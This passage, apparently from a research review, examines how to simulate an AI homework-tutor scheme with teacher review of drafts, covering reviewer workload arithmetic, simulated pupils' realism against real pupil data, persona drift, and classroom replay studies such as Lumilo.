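Simple arithmetic can therefore rule out an arrangement before anyone builds a simulation. If the school has one teacher and will accept at most three wrong messages per session, random sampling fails, however realistic the simulated pupils are. The last option follows *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, and that the remedy is to limit the flow.

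The result of this calculation depends on its inputs, including how "wrong" is defined. The LearnLM trial found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, and at that rate the session would contain fewer than two. But the human tutors in that trial changed about a quarter of all drafts, often because of pace or tone, which would mean about 300 changed drafts here. If each took a minute to fix, full review would need at least 18 teachers, and that number leaves no spare capacity for when pupils all write at once.

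The description should also cover what happens when the queue is too long. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. Above that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. In the homework scheme the limit is 20 drafts, because at 15 seconds each the last pupil in the queue waits five minutes. The report also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, since otherwise they could approve its work but not intervene.

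The most attractive option for a school with one teacher is for the teacher to read only the drafts marked as uncertain, but its success depends on how well the marks pick out drafts with errors. If the tutor marked drafts at random, the teacher would again catch about one error. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much AI systems can differ in this respect. They tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and its confidence, and a review policy determined which answers went to a clinician.

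GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on medical cases without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. These percentages may not hold for tutoring, but if they did, the 120-pupil session would need four teachers with GPT-5.4 and three with Sonnet 5.

A tester can compare review rules for finished audits by replaying saved answers, because the review comes after the AI system has done its work. In tutoring, an edited message changes what the pupil writes next. Chatrath and colleagues note that in such cases the tester has to run or simulate each policy separately.

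### AgentSchool's description in symbols

Ye and colleagues describe everything in the simulated school at step t as its state:

Xₜ = (pupils' states, teachers' states, Cₜ, Gₜ, Hₜ)

Cₜ is the current setting, Gₜ is the network of who interacts with whom, and Hₜ is the history of events. A teacher's state contains subject knowledge, experience from earlier lessons, beliefs about teaching, the current lesson plan and style settings. For the homework scheme, a modeller would have to add the number of unread drafts, a measure of tiredness and a state for the school leader.

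Nobody in the simulation sees the whole state. Individual i receives only an observation:

oᵢ = Ωᵢ(Xₜ)

Ωᵢ filters what participant i can observe. The teacher's observation is partial because they can see the queue and the pupil's messages but not whether the pupil has understood.

Each individual then chooses an action a, and the program produces the next state:

Xₜ₊₁ ~ P(Xₜ, a₁, …, aₙ; θ)

P is the transition rule and θ stands for all the settings, including the scenario and the teaching rules. The ~ means the program draws the next state from a range of possible ones, so two runs of the same evening can turn out differently and a single run is weak evidence. In one step, for example, a pupil might ask why a fraction flips, the tutor might draft a wrong explanation and the teacher might approve it unread. The program would then strengthen the pupil's stored misconception and add the exchange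 to the history.

A scenario is the specification of a setting, and Ye and colleagues give it six parts, C = (N, L, Q, U, B, τ).

| Part | In the homework scheme |
|---|---|
| Participants (N) | 120 pupils, the AI tutor, a teacher, a school leader |
| Relations (L) | Pupils reach the teacher only through the tutor; the teacher reports to the leader |
| Resources (Q) | Laptops, exercises, pupils' earlier work |
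| Activities (U) | Ask, draft, approve, edit, pause, log off |
| Norms and constraints (B) | No message goes out without approval; mentions of harm go to the teacher at once |
| Timing (τ) | Sundays, 7 to 9 p.m.; 15 seconds per review |

They warn that leaving one of these parts out of a simulation may lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. For example, if the list of activities lacked "log off", every simulated pupil would wait for an answer, and the scheme would look slow but harmless.

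Most of the role table fits this notation. What someone in a role sees goes into Ω, what they are allowed to do into U, escalation into L and B, and time into τ. Responsibility could be included in the norms, but it would affect the simulation only if the modeller made simulated people act differently when accountable, for instance by reading more slowly.

Timing needs particular care because an LLM playing a teacher doesn't run out of time in the evening as a real teacher does. In MiniCorp, a working week ends when every agent is idle and no message is on its way, or when the program reaches a preset limit. This makes runs easier to repeat, but an agent with twice the work gets a longer week, up to that limit. A simulation of the homework scheme has to count 15 seconds of the teacher's time for each review and stop at nine o'clock.

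The description should also include the teacher's other work. Of 30,248 work items in MiniCorp, only 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week. The rest were left over from the week before or came from colleagues. These figures describe a simulated firm, but a teacher is also unlikely to have two uninterrupted hours for reading drafts.

### What to cut when computing is limited

The rough calculation behind the earlier estimate of 34 million steps for a school year is:

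B ≈ N · H · (1/Δt) · c

Some letters change their meaning here. B is the computing budget, N the number of active individuals, H the length of simulated time, Δt the length of one step, and c the average amount of computation needed to simulate one individual for one step. For 120 pupils, a tutor and a teacher over 30 minutes, with a step every 15 seconds, the formula gives 122 individuals × 120 steps, or 14,640 individual steps per run. A hundred runs would take almost 1.5 million.

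Each way of saving can hide the fault that the school is looking for:

- **Scale.** Simulating 12 pupils instead of 120 saves almost nine tenths of the steps. But one teacher can read everything for 12 pupils, so the overload disappears. The modeller would have to cut the teacher's time in proportion.
- **Duration.** Stopping after five minutes saves five sixths. The backlog is then 180 drafts instead of 1,080, and the run ends before the teacher has had much reason to stop reading.
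- **Detail.** One-minute steps save three quarters, but the program then treats four reviews as one action and can't show whether the fourth got as much attention as the first.

Existing simulations make the same trade-off. Ye and colleagues cite one that followed four students for a whole year and another with more than 10,000 agents, and note that very large simulations often lose detail about individuals. The remaining option is to lower c. AgentSchool does this partly by giving the LLM only a pupil's relevant memories instead of the full history. For the homework queue, a modeller could go further and use plain numbers for arrival times and reading speeds, calling an LLM only when the wording of a message matters.

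### Details that two programmers would fill in differently

Two programmers could build different simulations from the same complete role table. Modellers have long used a standard template called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) to describe agent-based models, but it has no place for prompts or for the way a program turns an LLM's answer into an action. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes an extension that covers both, along with each agent's memory, its assigned identity, the exact model version and the validation.

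To show why this matters, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 LLM agents try to agree on one of two letters. The original prompt asked the LLM to predict, as an outside observer, what a player would do. With that wording, 7 of 20 runs settled on one particular letter. When the prompt addressed the LLM as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on that letter, about three times as fast. They used a different model from the original, and their other variations made no detectable difference. A programmer working on the homework scheme faces the same choice between "You are a teacher. What do you do?" and "Predict what this teacher will do."

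They also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main LLM call. Across the papers, 77% of the details about building prompts and interpreting answers were at least partly unspecified, though this figure is rough because one person did all the scoring. Only two papers gave even partial information on how often the program failed to interpret an answer. In a school simulation, for example, a simulated teacher might reply "Fine, I suppose, but check the second line", which the program can't classify as approve or edit. If the program counts unclear answers as approvals, the simulated teacher will be more careless than the modeller intended.

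### Specifying and comparing options

*EduPolicySim* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for comparing teaching plans in simulation and illustrates it with a three-week statistics unit for 120 undergraduates. The course and all its results are hypothetical, so the results are not evidence about how to teach statistics.

1. **Describe the students.** The instructor supplies quiz scores, written work and activity logs, from which the program builds student profiles.
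2. **Specify the policies.** Policy A starts with worked examples, concentrates practice in one block, gives immediate feedback and uses concrete contexts. Policy B starts with problems and hints, spreads practice over three weeks, delays feedback and uses abstract contexts.
3. **Simulate and analyse.** In the made-up results, A gives higher scores on routine procedures, but students with little prior knowledge soon stop improving. B starts more slowly and prepares students better for new problems, while anxious students lose interest as they wait for feedback.
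4. **Discuss the trade-offs.** The instructor worries about the weaker students and a curriculum coordinator about covering the material. They try a hybrid with immediate feedback and spaced practice.
5. **Update after real use.** Midterm results show that some non-native English speakers struggle with abstract wording, which the profiles had left out, so the instructor corrects the profiles and runs the simulation again.

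Policies A and B differ in four ways, so comparing only those two could not show which difference mattered. Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, and a simulation could run them all. The options for the homework scheme would cover which drafts the teacher reads, what the tutor sees, who is on call and what happens when the queue is full. The role table belongs in the second stage, and the workload arithmetic should come immediately after it, so that nobody simulates an option that needs nine more teachers than are available.

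Chatrath and colleagues use a stricter rule for the final choice. They estimate the reliability R(π) and cost C(π) of each review policy π, then choose the lowest-cost policy whose reliability reaches a target Y. They then freeze that policy and test it on cases not used in the selection. This keeps the tester from adjusting the policy until it happens to pass.

But the rule doesn't set Y, and a scheme could meet its target on average while most errors went to pupils who write unclear questions. Chatrath and colleagues allow an additional limit where the severity or concentration of failures matters. Peng and colleagues leave such judgements to the people involved, who may reasonably disagree. The school should settle the target and any additional limits before the first run, while nobody knows which option they favour.

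## Building simulated pupils and comparing them with real ones

A rehearsal of the homework scheme needs simulated pupils who ask questions, make mistakes, lose interest and log off. Designers have three main ways to build them, which differ in where the pupils' mistakes come from.

The easiest way to build a simulated pupil is to write a persona prompt, a description in ordinary language such as "You are 13, you find fractions hard and you give up easily." This doesn't specify which fraction problems the pupil gets wrong or why, so the LLM fills in whatever its training makes likely. Another option is to give the pupil an explicit store of knowledge and misconceptions, as in AgentSchool. A researcher can read the store, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. A designer can also train a model on real pupils' records, so that its mistakes are based on theirs. However, a school may not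 be free to share these records, and they usually contain little about any one child.

### AgentSchool's store of knowledge and misconceptions

In AgentSchool, each pupil has a map of concepts, and each concept has a mastery score between 0 and 1. A pupil can therefore be weak at dividing fractions and strong at adding them, where a persona prompt might say only "weak at mathematics". After each event, the program updates the score for a concept v:

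μₜ₊₁(v) = clip( μₜ(v) + α·q·r − β·d + γ·s )

- μₜ(v) is the pupil's mastery before the event.
- q is the quality and relevance of the teaching, and r is how much of it the pupil took up, which the program infers from the pupil's response. Because the formula multiplies them, a superb explanation that the pupil ignores adds nothing.
- d stands for forgetting, or interference from other material.
- s is support from a teacher or classmate, such as a hint.
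- α, β and γ are the pupil's own rates, so two pupils can gain different amounts from the same lesson.
- "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A pupil starts with a mastery score of 0.40 for dividing fractions, and all the other values in this example are invented. The explanation is good (q = 0.8), the pupil takes up half of it (r = 0.5), some earlier knowledge fades (d = 0.3) and the tutor adds a helpful hint (s = 0.6). If the weights are α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the teaching adds 0.08, forgetting subtracts 0.03 and the hint adds 0.06, giving a new score of 0.51.

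The formula doesn't multiply support by uptake, so as long as γ is positive, a hint raises mastery even if the pupil copies it without thinking. To reproduce the poor exam results of pupils who had practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor, a modeller would therefore have to make uptake fall whenever help was available. Ye and colleagues use the formula to convert events in a conversation into changes that a researcher can inspect, and don't offer it as a full account of learning.

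The store also has a record for each misconception, z = (v, p̂, p*, c, ρ). For the pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger, it could look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept (v) | Comparing decimals |
| The pupil's belief (p̂) | The decimal with more digits is larger |
| The correct idea (p*) | Compare the tenths first, then the hundredths |
| Evidence (c) | Ranked 0.35 above 0.4 on Monday |
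| Persistence (ρ), from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |

The persistence value distinguishes a settled belief from a slip. A simulated teacher can focus on the beliefs with high values and try to change them with a counterexample or a demonstration.

### The simulated geography lesson

Ye and colleagues tested this design in a lecture-style geography lesson for middle-school pupils. They compared their structured pupils with baseline pupils from an earlier role-play simulator, and paired each kind with three teachers: one that adapts its teaching to the pupils, a baseline one, and one that delivers a fixed script. They ran all six pairings on five LLMs, then used a fixed procedure to convert the dialogue and logs into mastery scores and a count of misconceptions.

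| Underlying model | Structured pupils' mastery: adaptive teacher | Baseline teacher | Scripted teacher | Baseline pupils' mastery, all teachers | Structured pupils' misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.13–0.14 | 11–12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.11–0.12 | 0–15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13–0.17 | 11–20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16–0.20 | 18–44 |
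| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16–0.20 | 2–11 |

Structured pupils finished with higher average mastery than baseline pupils in all 15 comparisons that held the model and teacher constant, although two of the GPT-5 differences were only 0.02. The baseline pupils had exactly two misconceptions in every combination of the five models and three teachers, so that number probably comes from the program rather than the lessons.

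The adaptive teacher did less well than its design would suggest. With structured pupils, it produced the highest mastery only on Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. The script did best on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the adaptive teacher came last on DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over the five models, mastery was 0.28 with the script and 0.27 with each of the other two teachers. A school that ran this lesson on only one model could have concluded that any of the three teachers was best, depending on the model it used.

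Ye and colleagues report one figure for each of the 30 combinations, with no repeat runs and no margins of error. The adaptive teacher's lead of 0.01 on Qwen3-32B could easily disappear in a second run.

Repeat runs would show whether the differences are stable, but not whether the pupils are realistic. The simulator computes the mastery score from its own output, and nobody knows what a real class would score after this lesson. If a real class would score 0.13, the baseline pupils would be the more realistic ones. Similarly, a program with a slot for misconceptions will tend to produce more of them, and 44 may be further from the real number than two. Ye and colleagues accept this and describe the experiment as a diagnostic comparison within the simulator. Its results support the claim that structured pupils give a researcher more to inspect.

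The recess simulations have the same limit. AgentSchool weakens the tie between two pupils after a conflict and strengthens it after a friendly exchange, so aggressive pupils become isolated partly because of this rule. The rule less obviously explains why the other pupils grew closer, or why the run with 30 pupils produced cliques and a few popular pupils at the centre.

### Real pupils make different mistakes

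Testing whether simulated pupils are realistic requires a record of what real pupils did in the same situation. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school pupils with a mathematics question. The chats came from Eedi, the platform used in the LearnLM trial. For each pupil message in the 382 test chats, they gave a simulated pupil the real conversation up to that point, had it write the next message and compared it with the real pupil's message.

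| Simulated pupil | Same type of message as the real pupil | Right or wrong when the real pupil was | Same mistake, when the real pupil made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of how this pupil behaves in this very chat | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| The same, with further training to raise its scores on these measures | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

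Training a small model on real chats worked better than prompting a large one on most measures, including the type of message and the wording. The prompted models seem competitive at matching pupils' right and wrong answers only because they usually answer correctly, and the real pupils did so more than half the time. Every method failed to reproduce pupils' specific errors (last column), the measure that matters most for testing a tutor's explanations. Even when given a summary that revealed the pupil's errors in advance, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one in five of them.

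An exact match is a strict test because a real pupil might not make the same mistake twice on the same question, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator would score. A school could also manage with simulated pupils that make the right mix of mistakes overall, without matching any individual. But prompted simulated pupils get the mix wrong too. They answer correctly and ask for information too often, and too rarely go off topic or simply acknowledge what the tutor wrote.

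Prompted models also write too much when they play pupils. Real pupils averaged 4.1 words a message, while GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 when given a sample conversation to imitate. When one tutor invited a pupil to enter an answer, the pupil typed "yes", while a prompted model thanked the tutor and named the option it would choose. The trained models wrote too little, averaging 2.3 words. Every method produced pupils who resembled one another, whereas some real pupils were curt, some were chatty and some sounded helpless throughout.

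In the homework scheme, these errors would make the teacher's evening look easier than it is. The AI tutor would get clear, polite messages with few wrong answers and would rarely have to work out what "idk" refers to.

### Simulated pupils know too much

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, directly measured how much more LLMs know than the pupils they simulate. They had 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, roughly 8 to 11 years old, to 750 questions about short texts. They prompted six LLMs to answer the same questions as if they were a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always answer correctly.

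The real pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% of answers right. The simulated pupils got between 95.6% and 98.5%, with almost no spread between strong and weak readers. Random guessing got 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the real pupils' than that of any prompted LLM. Better models moved accuracy further from the real pupils' level, raising it from 95.8% with GPT-4o-mini to 97.4% with GPT-5.4, and from 97.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 98.5% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A school therefore cannot assume that next year's model will simulate pupils more realistically.

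Balog and Bakken then limited what the simulated pupil could remember. The LLM read the text and noted at most four facts, the program removed the text, and the LLM answered from its notes. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap between simulated and real average scores fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. With GPT-5.4 it fell from 28.7 to 12.9.

Simulated pupils can have a realistic average score and still get the wrong questions wrong. Balog and Bakken therefore calculated the correlation between how hard each question was for simulated pupils and how hard it was for real ones, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Between two separate groups of real pupils, the correlation was 0.90. It was 0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with four facts and 0.41 for random guessing, perhaps because a guess succeeds more often on a true-or-false question than on one with several boxes to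 tick, which the pupils also found harder. The best simulated pupil, which searched the text for two facts relevant to each question, reached 0.46, but its average score was more than 20 points too high.

Two further checks by Balog and Bakken show that a matching average proves little. In the first, they changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average was right, and the correlation with real difficulty fell almost to zero. In the second, they discarded facts at random instead of letting the LLM choose the four most important, and the results were about as good. The improvement seems to come from giving the LLM less information, and there is no sign that it now reads as a child does.

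LLMs also do poorly when asked directly which questions are hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models questions and correct answers from four exams, then compared the models' difficulty ratings with the difficulty measured on real test-takers. The average rank correlation was 0.28. By exam, it ranged from 0.13 for medical licensing questions to 0.41 for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

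Prompting a model to take the view of a weak, average or strong student helped in some cases and hurt in others, although averaging over all the prompts raised GPT-5's result to 0.47. The more capable models also agreed with one another more than with the real test-takers. If a school asked three models which homework questions were hard and all three gave the same answer, their agreement would be much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

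### Training a simulator for each learner

More data about the individual is an obvious remedy. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each person by training a small model first on the pooled records of many learners and then on that person's own records. Pooling is necessary because individual records are short. The median writer in their collection of English essays by foreign learners had contributed three essays. They built 60 simulators: 30 for chess players, 15 for learners of English and 15 for mathematics students.

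| | Matches the learner's own response | | Reaches the correct answer after guidance | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim | GPT-5.4, prompted | StudentSim |
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

In one chess position where three real players chose three different moves, the simulators impressively reproduced all three. But they had 1,000 training records per chess player, compared with 153 per mathematics student and 73 per learner of English. In mathematics, the subject closest to the homework scheme, StudentSim picked the same answer option as the student 64% of the time, only about three percentage points more than GPT-5.4.

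For the right-hand columns, Yang and colleagues gave each simulator a problem, the learner's wrong answer and a tutor's explanation, and scored whether it then produced the correct answer. They did not compare this with what the real learner did next. In chess and mathematics, no real reaction existed, because an LLM wrote the explanations afterwards. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean a more realistic simulator. One that accepts every correction would score 100%, while a faithful copy of a pupil who misunderstands half of all explanations would score 50%.

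Yang and colleagues want a simulated pupil that responds to guidance for training a tutor, and they have some evidence that it helps. They trained a chess tutor with StudentSim as part of its reward, and experienced players judged 90.5% of its explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training. However, the reward also included separate checks for teaching style and for mistakes about the board, so the improvement can't all be credited to the simulated player. The players rated explanations and nobody measured whether a learner improved, so it is unclear how far the tutor had adapted to the simulator's quirks.

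### Simulated pupils like long feedback

A school may also want to know which feedback its pupils would find useful. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,478 evaluations by 321 first-year students at a selective Japanese high school, who rated AI-written feedback on their biology answers for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. Six LLMs then rated the same feedback.

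The rank correlation between LLMs' and students' average ratings for the whole group ranged from 0.06 for the smallest model to 0.64 for GPT-5. Adding students' personality traits to the prompt had unpredictable effects, raising the correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowering it from 0.53 to 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Individual students' ratings were harder to predict, with correlations of around 0.1 for many models. When the prompt included six of the same student's earlier evaluations, the best result rose to 0.48.

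The models tended to overrate feedback. Furuhashi and colleagues counted the cases in which a model's average rating differed from the students' by at least one point on the three-point scale. GPT-5 had 65 such cases, and its rating was too high in all of them. Twenty-nine involved feedback written to cover everything needed for the correct answer. The models also overrated feedback full of arrows and symbols, and sometimes justified a rating by citing agreement with a teacher's explanation that was not in the material.

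This bias would mislead a school about the problem that human tutors most often had to correct in the LearnLM trial, which was that the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. A simulated pupil biased towards thorough feedback would have continued the session.

### Drifting out of character

A simulated pupil may start out convincing but not stay that way, a problem researchers call persona drift. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using simulated students with different levels of ADHD symptoms, such as losing focus or acting on impulse. The students talked to a friend about their school day for 18 messages. Other LLMs, which were not given the assigned profile, rated the symptoms visible in each third of the conversation on a scale from 0 to 36.

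In free conversation, the rating for students with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points between the first third and the last. It fell by only 0.1 when fixed questions repeatedly covered lectures, group work and homework. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the profile may not have faded at all, since a free conversation can move to subjects where symptoms don't show, while the fixed questions give the student repeated chances to mention them.

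The simulated students' descriptions of themselves hardly changed in either case. A designer who checks for drift by asking a simulated pupil "do you still find it hard to concentrate?" will therefore get a reassuring but nearly worthless answer. The self-descriptions were also odd from the start. A model told only "You are a student" gave itself an average score of 18.2, almost the same as students assigned moderate symptoms (18.0), although outside raters gave it only 4.4.

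Longer conversations make the problem worse. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages on four models and rated symptoms from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. They then tried five kinds of reminder:

| Reminder | How much it slowed the decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, at fixed times | 22% | 10.9 |
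| The same, when the score had shifted | 27% | 10.6 |
| The full persona again, at fixed times | 35% | 13.2 |
| The full persona again, when the score had shifted | 38% | 12.9 |
| A new instruction about the particular symptoms that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

None of them stopped the drift, and reminding the model only when the score shifted worked no better overall than reminding it on a schedule. The tailored instruction worked best by far, but it causes a problem when testing a tutor. If the AI tutor really did hold a distractible pupil's attention, the monitor would register fewer symptoms and instruct the simulated pupil to be distracted again.

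Without reminders, the opposite error is likely. The simulated students in both studies became calmer while chatting with a friend who taught them nothing. If they also became calmer during a homework session, the tutor would appear to have improved their concentration.

Neither study compared its students with real ones, so a perfectly stable profile could still be a caricature. LLMs did nearly all the rating, using a questionnaire designed for adults. In the 18-message study, five psychologists also rated 20 of the texts and agreed closely with the LLMs. However, those texts were accounts of a working day, and the agreement is not evidence that a person with ADHD would have written them.

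### Which uses survive

Even unrealistic simulated pupils remain useful for finding faults that a person can confirm independently. If a simulated pupil types "idk" three times and the AI tutor gives away the answer, a teacher can see the problem in the transcript, however rarely real pupils behave this way. Unrealistic pupils will miss some faults, though, so a test that finds none is weak evidence that the tutor works well.

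Using simulated pupils to find confusing questions is defensible on the same terms. When several of them misread a homework question, a teacher can reread it in a minute and decide whether the wording is to blame, so a false alarm wastes little time. None of the studies above tested this use directly, but the nearest evidence, on question difficulty, suggests that questions simulated pupils get right may still confuse real ones. An LLM that scores 98% on a reading test will correctly answer many questions that confuse ten-year-olds. A school can therefore use the simulation to add questions to a teacher's list for checking, but not to remove any.

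Simulated pupils can also help estimate the teacher's workload, provided the LLM supplies only the wording of messages. The school should take arrival times, message lengths and drop-out rates from its own records.

Comparing two versions of a tutor is more doubtful, because a biased simulator can be relied on to rank them correctly only if its bias affects both equally. This condition often fails because models can overrate some kinds of feedback more than others, as they did with comprehensive feedback in the Japanese study. If one version of the homework tutor writes longer explanations, simulated pupils will tend to favour it for that reason alone. The comparison is safer when both versions write in a similar style and differ in something that can be checked in a transcript, such as how often they reveal the answer.

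The simulations do not support conclusions about particular groups, such as pupils with ADHD. The profiles are based on written descriptions of symptoms, the simulated pupils stick to them less as a conversation goes on, and the studies here did not compare them with the real pupils they are meant to represent.

Estimates of learning gains are also unsupported. None of these studies predicted how much real pupils would learn and then compared the prediction with a later test taken without help. Getting the right answer after guidance is a poor substitute for such a test, since the LearnLM pupils did much worse on the next topic. In AgentSchool, the size of a gain depends on rates that the modeller chooses. If α in the fractions example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the pupil's mastery would rise by 0.19 instead of 0.11, and only data from real pupils could show which rate is more accurate.

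## Representing teachers and supervisors, with simulated or real staff

The homework scheme also needs a teacher to approve drafts and a school leader to audit them. A school can't use its pupils freely in a rehearsal, but it employs its teachers, so it can choose between staff simulated by an LLM, real staff who answer simulated pupils, and real staff who respond to records of what real pupils did.

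### Who should play the staff

| | Cost | Realism | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated staff | Very low per run, after the work of finding out how real staff behave | They make only the lapses that the modeller builds in | Comparing many rotas, workloads and absences |
| Real staff, simulated pupils | Staff time for every run | Real reading and judgement; the pupils react, but not as children do | Timing the review and seeing which drafts teachers change |
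| Real staff, replayed records | Staff time, replay software and permission to use the records | Real pupils' words and mistakes, but the pupils cannot react | Checking whether alerts direct attention to the right pupils |

Rehearsals are far cheaper with simulated staff than with real staff. A hundred rehearsals of a two-hour evening would take 200 hours of a teacher's time. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulated a full year at a company of 15 LLM agents for $17.84.

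Having real staff work with simulated pupils is an established practice in teacher training. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) mentions a 2022 chatbot by Lee and Yeo that played a pupil with mathematical misconceptions so that teachers could practise responding. Some training programmes have an unseen actor control the on-screen pupils. This makes the pupils' reactions more human but raises the cost of each session.

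### Replaying a lesson in an empty classroom

The best-documented use of replay is in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019), which describes the design of Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose pupils work with an AI tutor. The tutor, which did not use an LLM, guided pupils step by step through linear equations. The glasses showed the teacher an icon above each pupil's head, such as a question mark for a pupil who was stuck.

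Before taking the glasses into real lessons, the team put name tags on the empty seats of a computer lab, logged each computer into the tutor as one pupil, and replayed the records of a whole class at their original speed. The teacher walked between the screens for 40 minutes, thinking aloud and saying what they would tell each pupil. A session took 90 minutes, including training and an interview. The first five teachers worked with records from remedial, average and advanced classes.

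The teachers could compare each icon with the work on the pupil's screen, and they often found the alerts too sensitive or not sensitive enough. At first, the "struggling" icon depended on a pupil's recent error rate. The team extended it to pupils who avoided the tutor's hints and to those who used the hints well but were still stuck. By the last two sessions, the teachers rarely disagreed with the icons.

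Replay also changed what teachers asked for. When researchers showed them storyboards earlier, teachers consistently rejected a system that would nudge them to leave one pupil for another, but during the replays they wanted more explicit recommendations about whom to help and how. They also found it stressful to see how many pupils were struggling when they could not help them all, and asked for a way to adjust the number of alerts. A teacher who agrees in a meeting to check every uncertain homework draft might want a different rule after an hour of checking.

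In six further sessions, Holstein and colleagues kept the design fixed and measured how long each teacher stood within four feet of each seat. The teachers spent significantly more time with pupils who had started with low test scores, and with those who went on to learn the least for their starting level. In seven earlier live classes without the glasses, how four teachers divided their time was not significantly related to either measure.

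Because the recorded pupils can't react to the teacher, their final scores are already fixed, and researchers can see whether the teacher found the pupils who went on to do badly. In a live class, good help may raise a struggling pupil's final score and so hide that the pupil needed it. However, the teachers with glasses were in a quiet, empty room and those without were in front of real classes, so the room may explain part of the difference between them. A few replay sessions without the glasses would have separated the effect of the glasses from that of the room.

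### What replay could not show

The team later used Lumilo in 30 live classrooms. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes an experiment with 343 pupils in 18 classes. Some teachers had no glasses, some had glasses that only let them view pupils' screens from a distance, and some had the full version. Pupils learned most with the full version. Nobody tested glasses designed without replay, so the experiment doesn't show how much replay contributed.

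The live lessons revealed problems that hadn't come up in the replays. One alert suggested that a pupil was abusing the tutor's hints. The teacher thought this was out of character, went over, and discovered that the pupil was colour-blind and couldn't tell the green of a correct answer from the red of a wrong one. Another pupil typed secret messages to the teacher into the box for equations. One teacher had felt little need to multitask during a replay, but with real pupils competing for his attention, he kept one pupil's screen in view while helping another.

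Teachers can also forget that a replay isn't responding to them. Halfway through a session, one teacher noticed that they were expecting an icon to change after speaking to a pupil who wasn't there. Teachers were often tempted to credit their own help when a recorded pupil improved. A school should therefore ignore any impression from a replay that the teacher's help was working.

For the homework scheme, a school could replay last term's pupil messages at the times they arrived. This would show how long a teacher takes to open, read and decide on each draft, and whether the teacher notices an urgent message in a full queue. But once the teacher sends a reply that differs from the original, the pupil's next recorded message may no longer make sense. The school could score only the first reply in each chat, or have a simulated pupil continue the chat after that reply. Holstein and colleagues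 suggest a related approach that mixes several live participants with replayed ones.

Arrangements that depend heavily on pupils' reactions to one another may need testing in live classes from an early stage. Holstein later worked on a tool that helps teachers move pupils between individual and joint work. Yang, Echeverria and colleagues tried its prototypes with five teachers and 199 pupils over 22 class sessions (*Pair-Up*).

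### What a simulated supervisor must get right

Simulated staff are the practical choice for hundreds of runs, but their attention has to lapse in roughly the way real staff's does. When an LLM checks drafts one at a time, nothing makes it read the last less carefully than the first. If the prompt tells it to be tired, it may complain of tiredness and still correct every error. It is safer for the program to decide, from stored numbers, whether the simulated teacher opens, skims or reads a draft, and for the LLM only to write the edits.

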